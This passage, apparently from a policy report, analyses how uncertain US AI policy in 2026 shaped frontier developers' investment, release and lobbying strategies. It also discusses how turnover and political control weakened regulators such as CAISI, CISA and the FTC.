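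SpaceX, whose AI business signed the White House Accord, is a better test because it trains its own models in its own data centres. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lose $900 billion in market value because of AI"), it planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027 for its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. SpaceX too shows no sign of delaying investment, though it could change its 2027 plans more easily than a finished building.

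### What share prices can and cannot show

Share prices respond to news within minutes, so economists often use them to measure the effect of a policy. In an event study, they compare a company's return on the day of an announcement with the return they would have expected given how the rest of the market moved. The difference estimates what investors think the announcement is worth to the company.

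An event study cannot easily separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of strictness, because most announcements change both. When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, chip companies escaped its export caps but no longer knew what the limits would be. A rise in their share prices that day would show only that investors thought the end of the caps mattered more than the added uncertainty. Shen's study of AI news and share returns has the same problem, because the coverage that made new rules clearer also showed investors how strict they would be.

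Option prices would be more useful than share prices for measuring uncertainty. Traders pay more for options when they expect a share price to swing widely in either direction, so option prices reflect expected volatility. A strict rule that everyone understood might lower a company's share price immediately without changing its volatility much. Baker and colleagues used this measure for financial companies and found that a doubling of uncertainty about financial regulation was associated with a rise of about 10% in expected volatility. Researchers could do the same for Nvidia or Google around each change in AI policy.

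The biggest recent share price movements had little to do with policy. The largest technology groups lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results in October 2026, according to Finance.ua, citing the *Financial Times*. Investors were worried about the rising cost of AI and, in Alphabet's case, slower growth in Google's search business.

### Why companies kept building

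Demand is the simplest explanation. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) concluded from the October results that demand for AI was "hot" and spending on it "monstrous". Revenue at Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% over the year. A company with customers waiting loses a year's sales if it postpones a data centre by a year, which raises the cost of delay in Bernanke's rule. Microsoft's reason for its October cut also fits. It blamed its suppliers, which a company hesitating over policy would not have needed to do.

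Strong demand explains why spending grew, but these companies spent so much that they probably had another motive too. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over in the third quarter of 2025 after paying for operations and investment. A year later they were $45.2 billion short. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion. Jens found that companies tend to put off raising money when politics is uncertain, but these two did not put it off. They may have been afraid of falling behind, as in the models of competition, or they may have expected very large profits later. Either motive would lead to much the same spending.

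A third possibility is that companies expected favourable policy. A company waits only because of the bad outcomes it can foresee, and for data centre owners in the United States those were fairly mild. Biden's order did not limit construction, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits, and the controls on Anthropic were severe but brief. Some proposals in Congress would do data centre owners much more harm, such as the Sanders and Casar bill to pause advanced AI development, but they would need Trump's signature to become law before 2029. Companies could reasonably have seen most of the policy changes as uncertainty about how well the government would treat them. Hassett and Metcalf's argument implies that they might even have hurried to build while permits were easy to get.

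This explanation fits Nvidia less well. An executive who remembered the company's losses on the H20 would have had good reason to delay making another chip specifically for China.

Developers may also have kept building because waiting was unlikely to make the rules clearer. Bernanke pointed out that uncertainty does not affect when companies invest if that uncertainty is unlikely to shrink soon. Companies can postpone a project until after an election because they know the date. In 2026 no one knew when the rules for frontier models would be settled. Congress seemed unlikely to settle them soon, and a developer that waited for the next president, in January 2029, would lose more than two years to its rivals.

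Waiting is even less useful when officials decide case by case. They decided what to do about Fable 5 after Anthropic had trained and released it. A developer cannot learn how officials will treat its next model by delaying training, because they have nothing to judge until the model exists. It can learn a little from how they treat other companies, but that gives it a reason to let a rival release first, not to stop building.

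The most important difference between AI and the cases economists have studied may be that uncertainty about governors' elections and tax changes eventually ends, while uncertainty from government discretion over individual models does not. That discretion can therefore be very costly to developers without delaying investment in the way Bernanke described. The cost would appear as lower profits or as larger cash reserves held against a bad surprise.

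Uncertainty may change where and what companies build more than how much they spend. Julio and Yook (2013), in *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital*, found that the money American companies send to their foreign affiliates falls sharply just before an election in the host country. It falls more than domestic investment does, and the drop is larger still in countries where governments often reverse policy. A company that doubts one country's rules can build the same data centre in another without changing its total spending.

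Policy uncertainty could also affect the type of investment. A company that is unsure what it will be allowed to sell might choose machines it can rent to anyone over a site built for one model, or might lease capacity so that someone else owns the building. Neither choice would reduce total investment, and a company might make both for reasons unrelated to policy, such as speed.

Capital spending totals also leave out what happens after a data centre is running, such as the delay to GPT-5.6 or the weeks that Fable 5 was offline. Smaller companies hardly appear in the figures. A start-up that builds its only product on another company's model has more to lose from a sudden restriction than Amazon does, but if it decides to wait, the four companies' $730 billion total will not change.

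## How frontier developers plan around uncertain policy

Frontier developers kept building in 2026, but uncertain policy changed how they released models and what they told investors. It may also have changed where they build and what they train, though there is much less evidence for that. Companies seldom give politics as the reason for a decision, and most precautions against a change in policy make sense for other reasons too.

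The table lists steps in order, from planning a model to selling it. "Documented" means a developer has publicly taken the step in response to government policy or security concerns. "Inferred" means the step would help, but nobody outside the company can be sure whether a developer has taken it or why.

| Stage | What could upset the plan | What a developer can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing sites | A state withdraws tax breaks or permits | Use several suppliers and locations | Use documented, motive inferred |
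| Training | Congress restricts some kinds of training | Write a safety framework that meets the strictest likely law | Mostly inferred |
| Testing | Officials ask for early access | Reserve time before launch | Documented |
| Launch | Officials object to a model's abilities | Release it to vetted customers first | Documented |
| Foreign access | The Commerce Department imposes export controls | Restrict access by country, owner or nationality | Documented for country and owner |
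| Government sales | An agency demands new terms | Set limits on use in advance | Documented |

### Computing sites

Anthropic buys most of its computing power from other companies, under contracts that last much longer than recent AI policies. By November 2026 it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It owes $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. One contract, with Amazon, runs until April 2036, and two presidential elections will take place before then.

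Many of these payments are fixed. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that, according to an earlier draft of its prospectus, Anthropic owed about 80% of its computing commitments whether or not customers used the capacity. It would therefore still owe that money if a government order stopped its sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month from December. If an 18-day shutdown like the one in June left all that capacity idle, Anthropic would pay about $1.9 billion for computing it didn't use. In practice, it could use much of the capacity for other models or for research.

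Holding cash is the simplest protection against uncertain policy. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at the coming year's rate. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this is most of the money the company has ever raised. There is no evidence that Anthropic kept it because of policy, and a company growing this fast would want a large reserve anyway.

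Using several sites protects a developer from local policy changes. In Texas, the Democratic candidates for governor and the US Senate promised in 2026 to work to repeal a 2015 law that gave the largest data centres 20 years of tax breaks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. A data centre's owner would at first bear the cost of losing the tax breaks, so a developer that rents is partly protected until its contract is due for renewal.

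Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller suppliers, mainly because it cannot get enough computing power. Its spare capacity is also limited, and Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* ("Anthropic goes public and warns investors") reports that the company's other sites might not be able to make up for the loss of a large one. More sites would not have helped in June, because the Commerce Department restricted the models wherever they ran.

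### Training

A developer has few ways to protect a training run from a new law. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is for its models to do more and more of the work of building their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic could probably comply with the disclosure and audit duties in the rewritten FRONTIER Act, but it would need a different plan under Ro Khanna's planned ban on models that build their successors.

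Developers are also vulnerable through their staff. Anthropic told investors that its public positions could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. The government has not taken any such action. It approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at the company between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. Even if all of them still worked there, they would make up only about 4% of its roughly 5,300 employees, though other staff may hold different visas.

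For rules about safety practices, a developer can write one framework that meets the strictest law it expects and use it everywhere. The three state laws are similar enough for this to cost little, and one outside audit might satisfy both Illinois's law and the White House Accord. If Congress later passed a weaker law, the developer would have wasted some money on compliance but would not have to redesign its procedures in a hurry.

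Applying the same approach to every possible law would be expensive. According to thezvi, Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. This is probably because hosting an evaluator takes up only some staff time, whereas a developer that slowed down alone would lose customers.

### Testing and launch

Developers can schedule up to 30 days for the June order's review. They may need more time with trusted partners before launching publicly.

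In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day. If a new model increased that by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, each day of delay would cost $18.4 million in sales. At that rate, a company like Anthropic would lose about $240 million over the 13 days of OpenAI's limited preview, $550 million over a full 30-day review, and $1.7 billion over the 90 days in May's draft order. The real cost would be lower if government testers worked alongside the company's own, or if customers were willing to wait.

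Testing a model before release doesn't guarantee a trouble-free launch. Quartz (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats all of a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers then found the narrower jailbreak that led to the June controls. A developer might still set aside time for testing, because officials who already know a model may be quicker to approve a fix.

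A staged release initially limits a model to a small group of users, so that officials and the company can watch them before millions of people have access. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lau and colleagues report that in a leaked memo, Altman called it a departure from the company's "preferred" method and hoped for something more "sustainable." A staged release delays sales and gives approved customers a head start over their competitors who don't yet have access.

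Before the June controls, Anthropic had split its model into a public version, Fable 5, and a version for selected organisations, Mythos 5. Fable 5 passed risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. The Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return first, which suggests that officials could approve a list of known customers quickly.

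Officials who approve a customer list may continue to influence who is on it. After the controls ended, Anthropic said in a statement that it would coordinate with the government before giving Mythos 5 to more domestic and foreign partners (MLex, 2026).

### Foreign customers

Developers can block a country more easily than a nationality. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on companies in China, Russia and some other countries to any business more than 50% owned by such companies, wherever it operates. CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* reports that an executive estimated the lost revenue at the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Some people in China still use American chatbots by disguising their location.

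The ownership rule did not help in June 2026, because the Commerce Department's letter covered foreign nationals even if they were inside the United States. If Anthropic had known each user's nationality, it could probably have kept serving Americans. But to find that out, it would have had to collect identity documents from a vast number of people and protect those documents from hackers, and some customers would have left rather than provide them.

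It is unclear whether developers will build such a system now. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors future US rules might require technical access controls and limit its dealings with customers linked to China. China might also restrict American models in return. A developer that builds the checks early would be better prepared for another letter like June's, but would pay for them even if no such letter came.

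### Government customers

A developer can decide in advance which government uses of its models it will refuse. In July 2026 OpenAI published principles under which it "will not support use" of its models for mass domestic surveillance or for decisions to use force without human judgement. Lau and colleagues note that the principles have no legal force and that OpenAI may change how it applies them. The company can therefore adapt when an agency's terms change, but customers and staff can't fully rely on the principles.

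Anthropic insisted on similar limits in its Pentagon negotiations and lost the business. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The direct loss was small because Anthropic gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts. The larger danger was that commercial customers would leave too. Anthropic warned investors that some might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

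### What companies tell investors

US public companies must list the main risks to their business. Most of these lists contain a lot of standard wording that would fit almost any company. For example, in the *Risk Factors* section of its annual report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft said that export controls restrict it from offering many products to certain customers in specified countries, a statement many American software exporters could also make.

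Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes political risk in unusually specific terms. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the company cited Trump's February order to stop using its models, the supply chain designation and the June export controls, and warned that similar actions could happen again. SpaceX had told investors only that it could lose business if its relations with government agencies worsened.

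Anthropic also said that politics might influence which models it releases, where it operates and which customers it serves, according to *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) ("Anthropic heads for the Nasdaq"). The company warned that officials might investigate it or enforce rules against it more strictly than against competitors.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic said an accident at another developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" for everyone. Even a careful developer has almost no protection against that.

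The length of the list is weaker evidence than its content. Anthropic's risk factors took up 93 pages and SpaceX's 38, but Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Lawyers have good reason to include everything, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a disclosed risk. The prospectus therefore shows which government actions Anthropic thought investors should know about, but not how likely it thought they were to happen again.

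Anthropic's results show little sign of serious damage. Its revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, just after the controls. Growth had been faster before, but thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to problems with Anthropic's models and to strong competition. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, investors paid $83 a share in November, above the company's original range of $70 to $78, despite some worry about what a Democratic Congress might do. The price may still have been lower than it would have been under settled rules, but a single share sale isn't enough to tell.

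### Lobbying for predictable rules

Developers also try to shape the rules they are planning for. OpenAI wants states to adopt a common baseline, so that something like a national standard emerges without Congress, an approach it calls "reverse federalism." If this works, developers will have fewer different rules to follow, and new state laws will be easier to predict.

Anthropic backs state bills that are each somewhat stricter than the last. Its head of state relations told Politico that the company wants legislation that "meaningfully raises the bar on safety," according to Lau and colleagues. Anthropic supported bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and was the first major developer to endorse the Illinois bill. This approach makes the rules stricter and, in the short term, less settled. But a developer that already follows demanding practices has less to lose from a strict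 law than its competitors do.

The two strategies overlap, since OpenAI also supported the Illinois bill even though it requires an extra audit. A common baseline can rise if both companies back the same bills.

In 2025 Anthropic lobbied against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which it called "too blunt," according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that White House staff working on AI came to see the company as an obstacle. That October, David Sacks accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

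Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests instead of the public's. Anthropic might well gain from rules that its rivals find harder to follow. But the charge about start-ups is weak against California's SB 53, because the bill's main duties apply only to large developers. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. That argument could still be right even though it is also self-interested, since Anthropic already had such programmes.

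Companies and their investors also spend money on elections, often through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The best-known industry group, Leading the Future, favours lighter regulation and launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that works on AI regulation, according to *Anthropic's $20M Political Play*. That is less than Anthropic earns in three hours at its third-quarter rate.

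A third group, the Guardrails Alliance, presents itself as a populist opponent of Leading the Future. By the end of June 2026, it and an affiliated nonprofit had raised at least $5 million towards a goal of $15 million. They spent $250,000 to support Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost his congressional primary.

These sums do not reliably indicate influence. The RAISE Act survived its sponsor's defeat, and so far neither side has won a federal law. Political spending can also create risks for the donor. Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and expected to keep doing so, and that its advocacy could provoke government action that similar rivals would not face.

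### Why some companies did not ask for clarity

In June 2026, Politico's industry sources were wary of asking the government to explain unclear rules because they feared export controls or what PYMNTS called "other blunt tools." Officials could punish a company quickly and without publishing a rule, so complaining was riskier than staying quiet.

Anthropic later made a similar point under its own name when it warned investors about selective treatment. The fear may have varied between companies, since Amodei and OpenAI both openly criticised the government's approach.

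Developers can seek clearer policy together through a trade association. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association told Politico that the industry was preparing "a coordinated push for an actual framework," The Next Web reports. A trade association can put questions to officials without revealing which company is worried. But its members have to agree on what they want, and Lekas warned that companies would keep getting unpredictable treatment unless they agreed on a standard approach to safety.

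If companies hide their confusion, they also hurt the government, because officials may believe their requests are clear. After the June order, KEYT reported that there was still a lot of confusion inside AI companies about the voluntary review.

### Who copes best?

Large companies are the best protected against uncertain policy because they can pay lawyers in every state, wait out a delay and send executives to the White House. Google and Microsoft also have large businesses that would continue if officials held back a new AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to fall back on, but in June they gained experience that others lack. Axios observed that both now knew first-hand what releasing a powerful model under the new system was like.

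Being large also has disadvantages. Officials concentrate on the most capable closed models, and Anthropic had to switch off its best products even though it had many lawyers. Its long computing contracts also give it higher fixed costs than a small laboratory would have.

Most of the state laws' duties do not apply to smaller laboratories, and a less capable model is unlikely to exceed the classified threshold for federal review. Planning gets harder when a small developer nears the frontier. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the August framework stayed private. A laboratory without good contacts in Washington may not know whether its next model will be covered, or whom to ask.

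Companies that build on other people's models have even less control. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target," in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A company that relies on outside models can design its product to work with several, so that it can switch if one disappears, but switching takes testing and the substitute may be worse at the task. Legion LegalTech sued over the loss of Fable 5.

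Developers of open-weight models avoid the August framework entirely. An open-weight model is also the safest choice for a customer worried about a sudden shutdown, because no order can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The exemption may not last. In July, reports that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models alarmed companies that depend on them. More than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the administration to preserve access to open models. The Little Tech Association, a new lobbying group for start-ups, warned that a ban would cripple companies that use cheap open models. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such a rule would be especially hard for open-weight developers to deal with after release, because they can't add safeguards to copies other people already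 have.

Uncertainty about American models may also lead customers to switch to Chinese ones. Senate Democrats claimed in August that the administration's unclear policy had led more American companies to use cheaper Chinese AI, according to Fortune (2026). This is plausible for companies that saw Fable 5 disappear overnight, but low prices would attract customers even if US policy were clear. Separating the two motives would require asking companies when and why they switched.

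## What policy changes do to the regulators

Frontier developers can prepare for a policy change by holding cash and hiring lawyers, but the agencies that oversee them depend on yearly budgets and on staff who could earn much more in industry.

Frequent changes of direction can weaken an agency even if each change is small. Staff leave when a new boss drops the work they came to do, and those who stay have less reason to learn skills valued only in government. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued that officials who care about policy will work to become experts only if they expect to keep their jobs and have a say in decisions. Companies will also share less with an agency if they doubt that its next director will keep its promises.

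Staff turnover reduces an agency's capacity even when every vacancy is filled. Suppose an agency has 40 testers, replaces leavers immediately, and needs a year to train each recruit. About four testers are in training at any time if 10% leave each year, and about sixteen if 40% leave. Experienced colleagues also have to spend time teaching them.

Officials may also put off decisions that their superiors could overturn. Such delays are hard to observe, but the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, the Entity List, may be an example. Lau and colleagues cite a Reuters report that by June 2026 the department had published no additions since October, its longest gap in more than a decade, although officials from several agencies had approved over 100 companies for listing. An under secretary reportedly held the additions back to avoid raising tensions with China. Although that reason is diplomatic,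 the staff who prepared the cases still have little to show for their work.

### CAISI's names and directors

CAISI has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

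CAISI's changes of director probably did more damage than its changes of name. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director because of his ties to the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall left in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, NIST, took over as acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

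Companies kept working with CAISI through most of this. OpenAI and Anthropic had begun under Biden, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing in May 2026. But the White House then told CAISI to take down its announcement of the three new agreements, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Nothing suggests that the agreements ended, but a developer would have had reason to wonder how much authority CAISI had to make them.

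In early June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's new order. Some of their colleagues resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was "working closely together".

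Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish again where possible. He supported giving the NSA a role but argued that CAISI's public reports helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. CAISI has still released some guidance, joining the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 16 October to publish ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). However, the practices do not include information for customers on how any particular model performed.

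### Money and staff

In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, only two months before the halt, the administration had asked Congress for an extra $16 million for CAISI, about $5 million of it for research and published evaluations. NIST's target for fiscal 2027 was eight published reports on frontier models with the increase, or four without it.

Estimates of CAISI's budget vary with what they include. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counts the money from Congress and half of a two-year government loan. It also estimated what CAISI would need to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, suggested an even higher figure at a July hearing covered in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

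| Amount per year | What it represents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's funding in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | FedScoop |
| About $15 million | Funding in fiscal 2026, including the loan | IFP |
| $20 million | Funding in Obernolte's bill | FedScoop |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | NIST |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of all CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan | IFP |
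| About $100 million | Obernolte's own estimate of what CAISI needs | FedScoop |

Congress gives CAISI $10 million, and Britain spends about eight times as much on its equivalent, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

The administration requested a funding increase for CAISI in a budget that would cut NIST as a whole by 54%, although about two-thirds of that cut came from ending one-off projects that Congress had added. The request would add 34 positions for CAISI to the 93 that NIST already had for all its AI work. Most of the new scientists would earn between $144,000 and $169,000. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Obernolte that they could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty".

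CISA, one of the agencies that Trump's June order put in charge of reviewing models, had a more abrupt reversal. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. The 2027 budget proposed cutting nearly 900 more positions, but in June 2026 the Homeland Security Secretary said he wanted to recruit about 600 people. Experienced security specialists who lost their jobs in 2025 may not want to come back.

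### Who directs CAISI?

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to the news website The Information. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

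In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or soften findings to please the industry, but the article did not cite a case of this. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

Even if everyone involved is honest, an informal arrangement leaves no order for Congress to examine or for the next president to revoke, and a developer negotiating over a test may not know whose approval it needs. Kratsios's office can't replace CAISI's testers, because it has only about 33 staff for all of science and technology policy, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

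Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, and the committee approved it unanimously. But a statute doesn't necessarily protect an agency from the president, as the FTC's experience in June showed.

### The FTC after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress designed the FTC to change slowly. Its five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A new president therefore usually had to wait for seats to open before the commission's policy fully changed.

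Trump fired FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overturned 90 years of precedent and ruled six to three that the firing was lawful because the protection against dismissal violated the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and must answer to the president.

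Lau and colleagues point out that the FTC's leadership can now change abruptly with each new president, or whenever a sitting president is unhappy with it. This makes its AI policy less durable. The ruling may also affect developers with European customers, because an agreement that lets companies send personal data from the EU to the United States relies on the FTC's independence. Privacy groups have asked the European Commission to withdraw from that agreement.

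The FTC's investigation of AI companies began after the ruling. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents and their safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Lau and colleagues. Axios wrote that this appeared to confirm Anthropic's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. The evidence of disproportionate scrutiny is thin so far, because both companies had admitted to serious incidents and both received subpoenas.

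An investigation like this is compatible with Trump's policy of self-policing. If a developer advertised safeguards it did not have, the commission could act without a new AI law. It could conceivably treat a public promise under the White House Accord the same way, which would give a voluntary pledge some legal force.

Since *Slaughter*, Trump has had the power to stop the investigation, because he could dismiss the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, if he disliked its direction. A company under investigation therefore has good reason to lobby the White House as well as answer the FTC. There is no public evidence that Trump has interfered. But if the FTC drops the investigation or brings a case against only one company, other developers will find it hard to tell whether the decision was based on the facts or the president's preferences.

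### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The three vice chairs are Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Clayton said the group would assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

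The group also has to consider how existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable for wrongdoing, according to Baker Botts. The group first met in the last week of October, more than three weeks into the 120 days.

None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and administers export controls. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael framed model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's inclusion partly addresses this concern, since his agency is responsible for consumer protection.

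Trump has also asked his science and technology council, which David Sacks helps lead, for a report on AI's risks. If the two reports disagree, developers won't know which one the president will follow.

### Accountability and speed

Supporters of closer political control can reply that somebody has to answer for decisions about powerful AI, and that voters can remove a president but not an FTC commissioner with five years left to serve. An agency close to the president may also get a faster response when it finds a problem. Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

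Political support seems to have helped the UK AI Security Institute without requiring it to keep its findings private. The institute lists the prime minister's backing among its strengths, alongside early access to leading models. It also publishes research and many of its testing tools, so outsiders can check some of its work.

Officials are harder to hold accountable when the public can't see who made a decision or why. Congress has had trouble finding out too. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to the committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Administrations often neglect requests from the minority party, so this does not prove that the department was hiding anything about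 AI. Democrats will control the committee in January and will then have the power to issue subpoenas.

Even some of Trump's allies want to protect CAISI from politics. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, argues for guarding CAISI's mission against "political turnover" and giving it more money. One way to protect the mission would be to let the president decide which risks matter and how to respond, while CAISI's staff decide what their tests showed and publish as much as security allows. A president could still ignore a finding, but would have to do so openly.

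### Did poor preparation cause the measures of June 2026?

Saif Khan, the former Commerce adviser, blamed June's improvised measures on a lack of preparation. In May, IFP had similarly called the government "largely unprepared" for Anthropic's Mythos model despite more than a year of warnings, and noted that CISA still did not have access to Mythos weeks after its release. IFP was arguing for a larger CAISI budget, but CISA's lack of access suggests poor preparation regardless of IFP's motives.

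Khan's claim goes too far if it means that the government had no experts. CAISI had already done dozens of evaluations, and the government had tested Fable 5 before its launch. More money might not have helped the government find the flaw that Amazon reported, since Britain's much better-funded institute tested the same model and did not prevent the surprise either.

A better-prepared government could probably have judged sooner how serious the flaw was. With enough staff and an agreed procedure, CAISI might have compared Fable 5 with weaker models, as Anthropic later did, before the Commerce Department sent its letter. But CAISI had changed directors twice since the start of spring, and the week Anthropic launched Fable 5, officials were arguing about who should evaluate models.

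Poor preparation explains less about which measures officials chose. CAISI had no power to order a quick fix, and an $84 million budget would not have given it that power. The White House had also seen GPT-5.6 for about a month before asking OpenAI to limit it, so it wasn't reacting to a sudden discovery. Poor preparation probably made the June measures hastier and harder to explain, but officials also lacked milder legal powers and had not settled who was in charge.

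## Whether to settle the rules early or keep them flexible

Congress could pass a frontier AI statute that gives officials milder powers and settles who is in charge. Many supporters of such a statute disagree about its timing. Some would fix the main rules now and accept a few mistakes, while others would keep the rules loose until the risks are easier to describe.

### The case for an early statute

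The argument has four premises:

1. Frontier developers need to know the rules before they commit money to a model and promise customers a launch date.
2. Only a statute can tell them, because a president can undo almost anything else alone.
3. A statute that got some things wrong would do tolerable harm.
4. If Congress waits, an incident will push officials into writing worse rules in a hurry.

Anyone who accepts all four should want Congress to legislate now. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a choice between regulation that is "well thought out and contestable today" and regulation that is "indiscriminate and panicked later". They think customers need predictability too, since large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may put off using new models if they can't tell how risky those models are.

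### Uncertainty and caution

Developers kept building through 2026, so they can evidently work without predictable rules. Some uncertainty might be useful, because a developer that doesn't know where officials will set the limits may keep well within them.

Richard Craswell and John Calfee found in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead people to take either more or less care. As an example of uncertainty increasing care, suppose a developer would lose 100 if officials restricted its model, and can spend up to 30 on extra safety work. If officials published a standard of 20, the developer would spend 20. If it knew only that they would demand 10, 20 or 30, with equal odds, it should spend 30, because stopping at 20 would save 10 but leave a one-in-three chance of losing 100.

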